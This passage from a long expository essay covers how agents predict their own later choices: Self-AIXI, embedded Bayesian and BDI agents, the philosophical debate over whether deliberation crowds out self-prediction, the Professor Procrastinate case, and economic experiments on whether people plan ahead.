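Self-AIXI learns about its environment in the same way, but it doesn't plan its later acts. Instead it has a second set of probabilities, over policies it might be following. If *h* is everything it has done and seen so far, its self-prediction is

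s(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) · π(a | h),

where the sum runs over the policies π in its class, w(π | h) is its present confidence that it is following π, and π(a | h) is the probability that π would lead it to do *a*. After each act, it multiplies the weight of every policy by π(a | h)/s(a | h), so policies that made the act likely gain weight. It then chooses the act with the highest expected reward on the assumption that its later acts will follow *s*. Later rewards count at any distance, with a discount factor γ for each moment of delay.

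The agent chooses an act that it estimates to be at least as good as the average of the acts its self-model predicts. That act becomes part of the agent's record, from which the self-model learns to predict choices of that quality. The agent then improves slightly on those choices, and the process repeats.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under three assumptions:

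1. The agent gives some probability to the environment it is really in.
2. It gives some probability to the policy it is really following. Researchers call this kind of assumption a "grain of truth".
3. Its policy is "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would happen if it acted differently than it does.

More exactly, the theorem compares the values of AIXI's and Self-AIXI's policies under the agent's current beliefs about the environment. The difference, averaged over the histories that Self-AIXI produces, approaches zero over time.

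In rough outline, the proof starts from the second assumption, which implies that the self-model gets better and better at predicting what the agent does. Since the agent always does what looks best given the self-model, the self-model eventually predicts those choices, and the best act is then hardly better than acting as predicted. So no single change of act would help much at the nodes the agent visits. The third assumption is needed to conclude that the policy as a whole is nearly the best. The one-step deviation principle gives the same conclusion without this assumption, but it requires that no single change would help much at any node, including those the agent never visits.

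To state the third assumption, define the shortfall at a point in the history as the value of the best policy from there minus the value of the predicted one. The agent compares the acts it could take now by the shortfall each would leave. The largest of these may exceed the shortfall after the act it really takes by a factor of at most 1 + α, on average, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. If a single change of act then gains less than β, the total shortfall is less than

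β/(1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18 times β.

Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation on five small problems. Both versions of their program simulated 500 possible futures before each choice. The ordinary version chose its own later actions in those simulations at random, while the self-modelling version used predictions learned from its record. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

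| Problem | Later acts at random | Later acts from the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Rock, paper, scissors against a biased opponent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The self-model made a clear difference in the last three problems. This is not surprising, because assuming that one will act at random is also a self-prediction, and a poor one for an agent that chooses carefully. The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run. Both programs also had two features that the theorem does not cover. They kept a search tree, which Self-AIXI does not use, and they began by choosing 20 per cent of their actions at random, a rate that fell over time.

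### Planning one step or several

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine them in an "embedded Bayesian agent", which assigns probabilities to whole universes that each contain both the agent and its surroundings. The agent can therefore learn about the rest of the world from its own actions. For example, if it may be playing a game against an exact copy of itself, its choice is evidence of what the copy will choose, as in action-evidential decision theory.

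Let ρ be the agent's combined prediction of its acts and observations, *e* its next observation and r(e) the reward it contains. Their one-step planner chooses the act with the highest

Q₁(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · V(h, a, e)].

The sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the expected discounted reward from that point on if the agent acts as ρ predicts. (The factor 1 − γ only keeps values between 0 and 1.) The *k*-step planner uses

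Qₖ(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · max Qₖ₋₁(h, a, e, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next act *a′*. It chooses its first *k* acts for their value, as in backward induction, and relies on the self-model for everything after them.

A one-step planner chooses only its next act by comparing values, and it predicts its later acts. Meulemans and colleagues stress that this differs from planning with a horizon of one, in which an agent would count only the next reward, r(e). The one-step planner also counts V, which includes all later rewards, so it starts the two-step plan if it is sure that it will finish, even though the next reward is a loss of 1.

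Meulemans and colleagues also point out that the self-model can come to predict improvement. Suppose an agent is still learning what the prize is worth, and its owner has made it start ten plans a month. It finished none in the first month, one in the second and two in the third. An agent that relied on its average would put its chance of finishing at 0.1 and value starting at −0.6. A self-model that includes the hypothesis of steady improvement may predict 0.3 for the fourth month, which makes starting worth 0.2. They call an agent with such a self-model "self-learning aware".

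They expect this to let the agent in effect plan further ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict choices made by planning *k* steps, planning another *k* steps using its predictions works like planning 2*k* steps.

The ten-step plan, with a cost of 1 per step and a prize of 20 at the end, shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent's self-model initially predicts that it will stop, and that someone keeps placing it at random points along the plan. At first, a two-step planner carries on only when one or two steps remain. Once its self-model has learned this, it also carries on when three or four remain, because the two steps it plans bring it to a point from which it expects to finish. After four such rounds of learning, it carries on from anywhere. A one-step planner at first carries on only when one step remains, so it needs nine rounds of this learning, which is in effect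 backward induction by experience.

### The second step that the agent never reaches

The agent may learn nothing unless someone places it partway through the plan. For example, a one-step planner's self-model might give a 0.2 probability of finishing the two-step plan. Starting is then worth −1 + 4 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the agent doesn't start. At the second node, it would choose between 4 for finishing and 0 for giving up, and would finish every time, so the prediction of 0.2 is badly wrong. But the agent never reaches that node and never sees itself finish, so offering it the same plan again doesn't correct the prediction.

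This happens whenever the self-model gives finishing a probability below 1/4. The error is hard to notice because the agent correctly predicts each day that it will not start. It is wrong only about what it would do after starting, and it never starts.

A two-step planner avoids the mistake. It replaces the predicted choice at the second node with the best one, so starting is worth −1 + max(4, 0) = 3, and it starts. It then finishes, and its self-model learns from this. By the counting rule in the first table, a single success would raise the predicted probability of finishing to 0.33. After that, the agent would start even if it went back to one-step planning.

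The agent has to plan further ahead when the plan is longer. If it expects to take each later step of the ten-step plan with probability 0.8, starting looks worthwhile only if it plans at least seven steps. It values its position after seven steps at 8.29, which leaves a total of 1.29 after subtracting the 7 it has lost along the way. It values its position after six steps at 5.83, which is less than the 6 it has lost by then. If its self-model predicts that it will stop at once, it has to plan all ten steps itself.

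### Which assumption rules this out?

The grain of truth is not enough to rule it out. Suppose the agent thinks it is following one of two policies, which it initially considers equally likely. Under the first, it never starts a plan but would finish one if it reached the second node. Under the second, it starts a plan one day in ten and then gives up 99% of the time.

Only the second policy starts the plan, and it then gives up. When the agent considers starting, it therefore expects to give up, so it doesn't start. But if it did reach the second node, it would finish, because finishing is worth 4 more than giving up. The first policy, which doesn't start but would finish from the second node, therefore describes the agent exactly, and the grain-of-truth assumption holds. After thirty refusals, the agent is 96 per cent sure that it is following the first policy. It still never starts, because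 it would take starting as proof that it was following the second.

The embedded agent needs a further assumption, a "grain of uncertainty", which requires ρ to give every possible history a nonzero probability. The agent then has a prediction for what follows any act, though it may be inaccurate. Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem shows that predictions become accurate along the history that actually occurs. They add that a planner with any *k* approaches the best policy under additional assumptions about ρ.

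Catt and colleagues' proof depends on its third assumption, which fails for the agent with the two possible policies if the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is offered a new plan every second moment. If the agent started a plan, its shortfall at the next moment would be about 36 per cent larger than if it refused, because it would expect to give up a prize it could get. The assumption allows a difference of less than 11 per cent.

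Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in some "exotic" classes of environments. However, the two-step plan is a simple environment, and the agent may know everything about it. The problem comes from the agent's beliefs about itself. A larger class of policies would not necessarily solve it, since the initial weights could still be higher for policies that start the plan and then abandon it than for policies that complete it.

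Another theorem in their paper, about learning to act optimally in the true environment, replaces the third assumption. It instead assumes that the policy the self-model predicts is worth almost as much, by the agent's beliefs, as a series of policies that learn to be optimal. This also excludes the mistake, but only by assuming that the agent already predicts good choices for itself. Catt and colleagues say they have not yet found interesting classes of environments and policies that meet all the theorem's conditions.

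### Building a class that contains the agent

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that the second assumption also lacked support. Catt and colleagues assumed that the policy class contained Self-AIXI's own policy but didn't construct a class for which this was true.

The difficulty is circular because what Self-AIXI does depends on its self-model, which depends on which policies are in the class. If the class lacks the agent's policy, adding it changes the self-model. The agent may then act differently, and its new policy may also be missing from the class.

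Wyeth and colleagues avoid the circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a given level, even if the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly at that level, the oracle may answer at random, which keeps it from contradicting itself.

Their class contains every policy that a program can compute using such an oracle. They prove that this class includes a version of Self-AIXI whose self-model covers the whole class, though the agent may have to choose at random between actions it values equally. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a computer can approximate them as closely as one likes, but there is no way to determine how close the approximation is at any given point.

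The construction settles the second assumption for these classes and leaves the third open. Wyeth and colleagues call the third "slightly unnatural" and say that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

They also found a mistake in one of Catt and colleagues' equations, which fails to update the self-model on the act the agent is considering. They think Catt and colleagues did not intend this, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper. But the mistake can reverse a choice. In the example of the "finishers", who start plans more often than other people, an agent that updates on the act starts the plan, but one that used the mistaken equation would refuse. Each refusal would also make that agent surer that it was not a finisher, and the first would lower its probability of being one from 20 per cent to under 3.

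### Acting at random now and then

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the third assumption by changing the agent. Its version of Self-AIXI usually takes the act that looks best, but with a small probability τ it picks one of the *m* available acts at random. It therefore takes each act with probability at least τ/m, whatever its self-model predicts.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the agent faces the two-step plan every day. It starts by accident about one day in twenty. Once it has started, it finishes with probability 0.95, giving up only through a random choice. If its self-model has a grain of truth, the agent eventually learns this probability from the accidental starts. Starting is then worth −1 + 4 × 0.95 = 2.8, and the agent starts whenever it isn't choosing at random.

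The proof uses the same idea, that an agent's predictions become accurate for futures it has a real chance of bringing about. Random acts give every short sequence of acts such a chance, so the predictions also become accurate for what would follow if the agent departed from its usual behaviour. Kim and Lee use this to bound the agent's total shortfall. The shortfall now is at most what the agent loses by its present choice plus γ times the shortfall at the next moment, after an act chosen to make this bound hold. They apply this step repeatedly along a possible future. After *L* moments, what remains of the original shortfall is at most γᴸ, which becomes arbitrarily small as *L* grows. The losses from individual choices shrink as the predictions improve, except for the part that the random acts cause.

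Kim and Lee still make the grain-of-truth assumption and also rely on reflective oracles to satisfy it. Their result is slightly weaker than convergence to the best policy, because the agent never stops making random choices. In the two-step plan with τ = 0.1, it eventually averages 0.95 × 2.8 = 2.66 per plan instead of 3. A smaller τ would reduce this loss, but the agent would take longer to learn that it finishes plans.

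In long plans, the wait can be very long. If the self-model predicts that the agent will stop at every step of the ten-step plan, the agent needs nine random steps in a row to reach the last node, where it would choose to act. With τ = 0.1, this happens about once in 500 billion attempts. The theorem still holds because it sets no time limit. In the proof, the bound on the prediction error grows by a factor of *m*/τ, here 20, for each step into the future.

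Kim and Lee's paper is mainly about another agent, AIQI, which does not model itself and its environment separately. It learns from its record how much total reward tends to follow each act. Its later choices help produce that reward, so its forecast of the reward implicitly predicts those choices. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI, again with random acts and a grain of truth.

AIQI can go wrong when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose that agent always started the two-step plan and then gave up. Starting led to a loss of 1 every time, so AIQI would refuse to start, even though it would finish the plan if it did. AIXI would use the same history only to learn about the environment and would plan to finish. Kim and Lee prove that there are cases where policies such as AIXI learn to act optimally from another agent's history but AIQI remains far from optimal.

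### Reading the prediction off one's own program

An agent that can inspect its own program can predict its actions without first learning from experience. In *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025) built agents that predict their later behaviour by simulating it. The developer of a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent gives it a library of plans for reaching its goals, and in each situation the agent ranks the actions that its plans suggest.

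In one example, an agent has to cross a grid to a destination. Its developer expected open ground and programmed it to move each time to the neighbouring square nearest the destination, but a wall blocks the way. When the agent reaches the wall, it steps to the right. The nearest square is now the one on its left, so it steps back, and it repeats this forever.

To foresee problems, the agent starts with the first action on its list, uses a model of the environment to predict the next state, looks up what it would do there, and repeats. This simulates one future instead of a tree of possible futures, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The agent then checks that future for problems such as a missed deadline, a forbidden state or a return to a square it has already visited.

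An agent that does only this gives up as soon as it foresees failure. A more advanced version searches through the other acts on its lists until it finds a state from which its usual first choices would take it to the goal. This resembles *k*-step planning with a self-model, except that *k* is not fixed in advance. The agent chooses as many acts as it needs to reach such a state, then acts as it normally would. The search can take a lot of computation, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of acts the agent has to choose.

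Hübner and colleagues tried this on grids with three shapes of wall. On the grid with a straight wall, the agent that didn't look ahead never reached its destination, and the agent that only predicted problems stayed where it was and wasted no moves. The agents that searched found ways round the walls. The researchers compared searches that changed course as early as possible, as late as possible, or somewhere in between. With the straight wall, changing course as late as possible needed the least searching and kept closest to the developer's preferences.

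The agent's first forecast describes what would happen if it simply followed its program. When that forecast shows a loop, the agent does something else and avoids the loop. The forecast it makes after the search describes what it goes on to do, because it returns to its usual choices once it has got round the wall. That forecast was reliable in these tests because the agent had a perfect model of an environment that only its own actions could change.

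Simulation also lets an agent look up what its program would do at the second step without having been there, whereas a learning agent never reaches that step. If the program's first choice is to give up and its second is to finish, the search will find the second. But the agent only checks whether it can reach its goal without running into a problem, and doesn't compare the prize with the costs. If each step cost 3 and its goal were to win the prize of 5, it would carry out the plan and lose 1, unless its developer had listed spending too much as a problem.

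## Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

The grid-crossing agent predicts that it will step back and forth forever, and then does something else because of that prediction. Anyone deciding what to do this minute is in a similar position. Whatever she predicts about her choice, she can still choose otherwise, so it is unclear how the prediction helps her. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that she should not predict her choice, a view Levi summarizes as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

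Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this thesis. On the weak version, a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. If the strong version also covered her later choices, she would have no predictions of those choices to put into the value formula.

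### Betting on one's own act

In the main argument, probabilities are betting rates. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if it rains, and a woman is equally willing to buy or sell it for 4.50. Her betting rate for rain is 4.50/10 = 0.45, which on this view is also her probability of rain.

Suppose she is choosing between going out this evening, which is worth 5 to her, and staying in, which is worth 2. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she goes out. She now has four options.

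| Option | Value if the ticket costs 9 | Value if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket and go out | 6 | 5 |
| Go out without a ticket | 5 | 5 |
| Buy the ticket and stay in | −7 | −8 |
| Stay in without a ticket | 2 | 2 |

At a price of 9, she does best to buy the ticket and go out. Even at 10, she loses nothing by buying it as long as she goes out. She would therefore pay any price up to the full prize, which makes her betting rate for going out 1. If her probability equals her betting rate, she is certain she will go out, and the weak thesis implies that staying in is no longer an option for her.

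Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if agents had probabilities for their options, only the rational options would be open to them, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, he denies that agents have such probabilities.

Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, shows that she may have no betting rate. Suppose the ticket pays if she stays in. Going out is otherwise better by 3, so she will buy the ticket and stay in if it brings her a net gain of more than 3. A ticket that costs 8 and pays 12 is worth buying, but one that costs 4 and pays 6 is not. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so no single rate describes which bets she will accept.

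Rabinowicz objects to Levi's argument on the grounds that a person may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each separately. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, a woman who doubts that she will go out should not pay 10 for a ticket that pays 10 if she does. Levi replies that buying the ticket and going out is a single option under her control, which leaves no room for doubt. He says that if she considers the ticket by itself, she is predicting whether she will go out and no longer deliberating about it.

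Rabinowicz accepts that offering someone a bet on her own act changes her reasons for doing it, so the bet can't measure how likely the act was beforehand. He concludes that ordinary bets cannot measure every probability. He suggests instead a commitment that would not change her motives, in which she agrees to a price for a ticket without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If she thinks she is 70 per cent likely to go out, the only price she will accept for a ticket that pays 10 if she does is 7. At 6 she might have to sell, and at 8 she might have to buy, with an expected loss of 1 either way. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because people usually have some idea which side of the bet they will be on. The method also assumes that she judges a commitment by its worst expected result.

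The betting argument therefore establishes a weaker claim than the strong thesis. Levi says in his 2007 paper that an agent could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself. He thinks these probabilities would be useless, because she could not use them to calculate what those options are worth.

### What such a probability could be for

Spohn also argues that a decision-maker does not need to know how probable each of her possible acts is, because she picks the one she likes best regardless. Rabinowicz replies that these probabilities could save her effort, since she need not spend long considering an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take. They could also explain some kinds of indecision. In a well-known example, a man must choose between two towns, and Death, who is good at predicting such choices, is waiting in one of them. As the man leans towards one town,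 he becomes more confident that Death is there, and so starts to lean towards the other.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, goes further and argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to being an agent. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his model. As the woman comes to see more reasons for going out, she becomes more confident that she will decide to go out, and by the time she is certain, she has usually decided. She doesn't need prior evidence for this belief, because having it makes it true. But Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

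Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Suppose a diner thinks in the afternoon that he is 50 per cent likely to order red wine that evening. On the strong thesis, this probability vanishes when he starts to choose and a new one appears when he has chosen, although he has no new evidence that would normally justify either change. Other beliefs lose their probabilities too. If a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq is sure that his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may predict a person's choice when she may not, since she usually has better evidence than they do.

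Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over in the garden. Reporting that she is 75 per cent sure would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price regard deliberation as another case of changing one's mind, which takes time.

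Liu and Price also give a deeper reason. A person asked whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, not her own mind. Likewise, a person asked what she is about to do considers what to do. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. Liu and Price think the second question then only repeats the first.

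They allow that the guest might remember an earlier estimate, or that his phone might predict his order while he hesitates. Whether either counts as his own probability depends on how one uses the word. They conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about terms, since both let a deliberating agent set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova states the thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent cannot rationally take such evidence into account. Hájek's disagreement looks more substantial, because he thinks probabilities for one's own options have several theoretical uses.

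### The present choice and later ones

The guest can reasonably predict tomorrow's order, and most defenders of the thesis accept such predictions. Levi thinks an agent can predict her own later choices the same way she predicts other people's. Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting account of probability in the 1920s, also thought a person could ask about a later act, "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

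Frederic Schick disagrees, arguing that a person can agonise over a future choice in advance, so it is already an option for her and she can't be certain how it will turn out. Rabinowicz replies that backward induction would then sometimes be impossible. In his example, the first of two players can end a game at once, giving each player 9, or pass. If she passes, the second player can end it with 0 each or pass back to her, and she then chooses between 0 each and 10 each. The first player has good reason to pass only if she predicts that she will choose 10 each at the end.

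An agent considering a multi-step plan therefore needs to predict her later choices, but she does not usually need to predict the one she is making now. The value of starting the two-step plan, −1 + 4*p*, depends on the chance *p* that she will finish if she starts, but not on the chance that she will start. The strong thesis allows her to have *p*, because it rules out only unconditional probabilities. It does rule out an overall probability of finishing, which together with *p* would imply a probability of starting. Suppose she thought she was 80 per cent likely to finish if she started and 40 per cent likely to finish overall. Since she can't finish without starting, she would have to think she was 50 per cent likely to start. But she doesn't need the overall probability of finishing to make her choice.

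In some problems, a prediction about something else commits the agent to a prediction of her present act. The absent-minded driver decides the same way at both junctions, so his estimate of what he will do at the other junction applies equally to this one, as Rabinowicz notes. An LCDT agent begins with a prediction of its present act, namely its prior over that act.

The woman who might be a "finisher" is a less obvious case. When she ignores what starting would show about her, she puts her chance of being a finisher at 20 per cent. She also knows that 69.2 per cent of people who start are finishers, compared with 2.7 per cent of those who don't. These figures are consistent only if her chance of starting is

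(0.2 − 0.027)/(0.692 − 0.027) = 0.26.

Levi does not count Newcomb's problem as a proper decision problem, because an agent who assigns a probability to the closed box being full is committed, given the predictor's record, to a probability for her own choice. Joyce denies that causal decision theory forces agents to predict their own acts.

On Levi's view, an agent who could choose both steps of a plan now could not predict whether she would finish it, because finishing would be part of her present choice. If she chooses one step at a time, she has to predict whether she will finish. Levi concludes that choosing a complete strategy at the outset and choosing at each node are different problems, although decision theorists often treat them as equivalent.

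### Being certain and still deciding

Hieronymi (2026), in the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can be certain of a choice and still have to make it. If she is right, even the weak thesis is false. She distinguishes the question "Will I lose?", which a tennis player answers by looking at evidence such as her opponent's form, from "Shall I lose?", which the player answers by looking at reasons such as saving her strength for another match. However much evidence the player gathers that she will lose, it never amounts to a decision to lose.

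Most philosophers writing about this subject discuss people who predict they will fail. Hieronymi starts with the "happy cases", in which people predict they will do what they have good reason to do. A woman may be certain she will marry her partner, for the same reasons her best friend is. She still has to decide to marry him, and it would be unreasonable of her not to.

One could object that she is certain only because she has in effect already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A friend who knows a man well predicts that the man will adopt a child, and the man believes it. But he doesn't yet see the reasons as his friend expects him to, so he hasn't decided. As he works through them and comes closer to adopting, he can stay confident in the prediction, and if anything his confidence grows.

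On Hieronymi's account, a decision has a point when the outcome depends on it, whether or not the outcome is certain. Someone with a gene that carries a 30 per cent risk of a fatal illness may be unable to affect that risk, so she has nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain only because the man will decide in favour of it, so his decision still has a point. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't challenge the point Levi and Joyce share, which is that the man's likelihood of adopting the child is not his reason for doing so.

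A prediction of a later choice, however, can be a reason for the present one. Hieronymi's examples include a whistle-blower who comes forward partly because she is confident that her resolve will hold. If evidence that she will persist can properly count in favour of coming forward, evidence that someone will fail later can presumably count against taking a first step. So a person who refuses a first step because he expects to fail later is not mistaken simply because he relies on a prediction.

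### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard example of such a refusal. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and nobody is better qualified. The best result would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst result. If he declines, someone less qualified will review the book. We can value these three results at 4, −6 and 0 respectively.

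Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept. Under actualism, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, he should compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. Accepting would lead to −6, so he should decline. Under possibilism, he should take the first step of the best course open to him over time. He can accept and then write, which is worth 4, so he should accept. Under securitism, which Douglas Portmore has developed, he should choose the best course that he could secure by what he decides and intends now. The answer then depends on whether an intention he forms today would lead him to write the review.

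The table compares three versions of the case. It shows what he should do today according to each view and what would result, given how he would behave later.

| What is true of him | Actualism | Possibilism | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resolution would get him to write | decline: 0 | accept: −6 | decline: 0 |
| He would write if he accepted with a firm plan to start on Monday, but if he accepted he would not make one | decline: 0 | accept with the plan: 4 | accept with the plan: 4 |
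| No resolution would work, but a bet with a colleague, which lowers the total by 1, would make him write | accept and bet: 3 | accept without the bet: −6 | accept and bet: 3 |

In the first version, following possibilism leads to the worst result. In the third, possibilism also implies that he should not make the bet, since the best course open to him is to write the review without one. A possibilist can reply that he was right to accept and that his mistake was not writing the review. That is a fair judgement of his conduct as a whole, but it doesn't help him decide how to answer the editor's invitation if he already knows what he will do.

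Actualism seems too lenient in the second version, because it treats his present lack of a plan as fixed even though he could make one now. An actualist can avoid this by counting "accept with a firm plan" as a separate option. Actualism then gives the same answer as securitism, so the two views differ mainly in which of his present attitudes they treat as fixed. Securitism is close to Rabinowicz's wise choice, in which an agent chooses among the plans it would carry out.

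He may also be unsure whether he would write. If he thinks he would do so with probability *p*, accepting is worth

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

so an actualist who goes by expected value tells him to accept if *p* is above 0.6. Possibilism tells him to accept at any *p*, as long as writing is something he could do. If he wrongly puts *p* at 0.5, he will keep declining and never discover the error, like the learning agent that never reaches the second step.

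### Is the prediction an excuse?

Many people feel that Procrastinate is letting himself off too easily. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White describes a man with a similar attitude, who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. The man agrees that there are better uses for it but insists that he is only predicting, as anyone who knows him would. White sees this as a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for deceiving oneself about one's own freedom, because the man speculates about what he will do when it is up to him to decide.

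The actualist can reply that a prediction doesn't excuse what it predicts. Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept the review and write it, even though he ought not to accept. These claims are consistent because the first is about the whole plan, while the second is about accepting, given that he would not write. He is still at fault for being someone who would not write the review. If he ignored that fault and accepted, the editor and the book's author would suffer.

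Hieronymi also thinks he should decline if he can't find a way to make himself write. Simply strengthening his resolve would be irresponsible, given what is at stake for others. She still sees a defect in him, because he can't count on his later self to act on his present judgement and has to plan around that self as if it were someone else. But by declining, he at least avoids the bad decision he predicted. White gives a similar example of someone who expects to say something cruel if he phones his mother on Mother's Day, and suggests that he email her instead.

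The charge of evasion is stronger when a person makes the bad decision now because he expects to make it later. White's example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told him one, and Pierre reasons that he will almost certainly reveal it eventually, so he may as well do it now and impress the people he is with. Suppose revealing the secret does 10 units of harm whenever it happens, impressing people is worth 2, and he is 95 per cent likely to reveal it later if he keeps quiet today. Telling now is worth 2 − 10 = −8, and keeping quiet is worth 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5. An actualist who only compares these totals has to recommend telling.

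White blocks this result with a rule against opportunism. A person may not use his expected wrongdoing to obtain benefits that he would have to give up if he were more virtuous. Without the 2 for impressing people, telling is worth −10, so Pierre should keep quiet. The rule still lets him limit the damage. In a second version, telling now would do 3 units of harm, while telling later would do 10. Telling now is then worth −3 and keeping quiet −9.5, so White accepts that Pierre may tell. Under possibilism, he should keep quiet in both versions, which in the second would probably leave his friend much worse off.

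Hieronymi would state the rule slightly differently, saying that when Pierre looks for the next best thing to do, he should still reason from the values he would want to act on if he could rely on himself. She does not accuse either Pierre of bad faith in Sartre's sense, since neither denies that the decision is his. The first Pierre's mistake is to act on the kind of reason that he already thinks would be a bad one later. White's rule and Hieronymi's both require distinguishing benefits that may count in a plan to limit the damage from benefits that may not, and the value formula does not make this distinction.

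If Procrastinate accepts the invitation anyway, he will eventually sit down with the book and have to choose whether to write the review. Writing it will then be worth 10 more than not writing it, however likely he is to do it. His record may still convince an onlooker that he won't write it, but it gives him no reason not to. If he then puts the book away, Hieronymi would call this ordinary weakness of will, which is no more puzzling when everyone expected it.

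## Experiments on whether people anticipate their own later choices

Economists who study whether people foresee their later choices are usually reluctant to ask them. *Do People Plan?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) explains why. People who don't have to carry out the plan they report have no incentive to report it honestly, and people who do have to carry it out are making a commitment instead of a prediction. The question may also prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have. Bone and colleagues therefore designed a problem in which a person's first choice shows whether she has thought about her second.

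### A test that assumes only that people prefer more money

In this problem, a subject chooses Up or Down, and a computer then moves up or down at random. She chooses Up or Down again, and a last random move determines which of two amounts she wins. Each random move is equally likely to go either way. The table shows the amounts in one version.

| First choice | Computer's move | If she then chooses Up | If she then chooses Down |
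|---|---|---|---|
| Up | up | £8 or £13 | £16 or £8 |
| Up | down | £6 or £20 | £6 or £18 |
| Down | up | £15 or £17 | £2 or £4 |
| Down | down | £20 or £8 | £8 or £0 |

One of the two options at the second choice is always better. For example, £16 or £8 is better than £13 or £8 for anyone who prefers more money, whatever her attitude to risk. A subject who foresees that she will take the better option expects £16, £8, £6 or £20 after choosing Up, and £15, £17, £20 or £8 after choosing Down. The average is £12.50 for Up and £15 for Down, so she starts with Down. If she ignores her second choice and averages all eight amounts on each side, she gets £11.88 for Up and £9.25 for Down, so she starts with Up.

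Bone and colleagues gave each subject four problems of this kind and paid out on one of them. One group made the two choices one after the other. A second group committed to their later choices when they made the first. In a third group, one person made the first choice and a partner made the second, and both received the same payment.

| Group | Size | Right first choice | Right second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
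| Two choices in turn | 55 people | 34% | 97% |
| Commitment in advance | 45 people | 33% | 93% |
| Pairs | 26 pairs | 31% | 93% |

The second choices show that nearly everyone had the preferences the test depends on. Yet people made the right first choice less often than they would have by tossing a coin, so confusion alone can't explain their mistakes. In the first group, 23 of the 55 people never made the right first choice and only seven made it every time. Bone and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of people meant to make the wrong choice, and that everyone made a choice they didn't intend about 13 per cent of the time.

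These people were not making the stopping assumption, since a subject who never made the second choice would win nothing after either Up or Down. Treating all eight amounts as equally likely means predicting that one will make the second choice at random. If a subject expects to take the better option with probability *q*, her average winnings are 11.25 + 1.25*q* after Up and 3.50 + 11.50*q* after Down. If she goes by the average, she should choose Down whenever *q* is above 0.76. Distrust of her later self could therefore justify choosing Up only if she expected to make an obvious mistake at least about one time in four, whereas people actually made one about three times in a hundred.

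The pairs did no better, which suggests that people overlook the next choice whoever will make it. Experience helped little. From the second problem onwards, the first players were right only 35 per cent of the time, even though they could see that their partners nearly always chose well.

Bone and colleagues had expected that committing in advance would make people think harder about the first choice. The share of right answers in that group rose from 29 to 40 per cent over the four problems, but it was no higher overall than in the other groups. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that someone who picked Up had to state only what she would do after Up. She could work out that Up would bring her £16, £8, £6 or £20 without working out what Down would bring. In a simpler experiment, reported in *Do People Plan Ahead?* (2003), the same researchers had already found people who did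 not plan.

### Naive, resolute or sophisticated?

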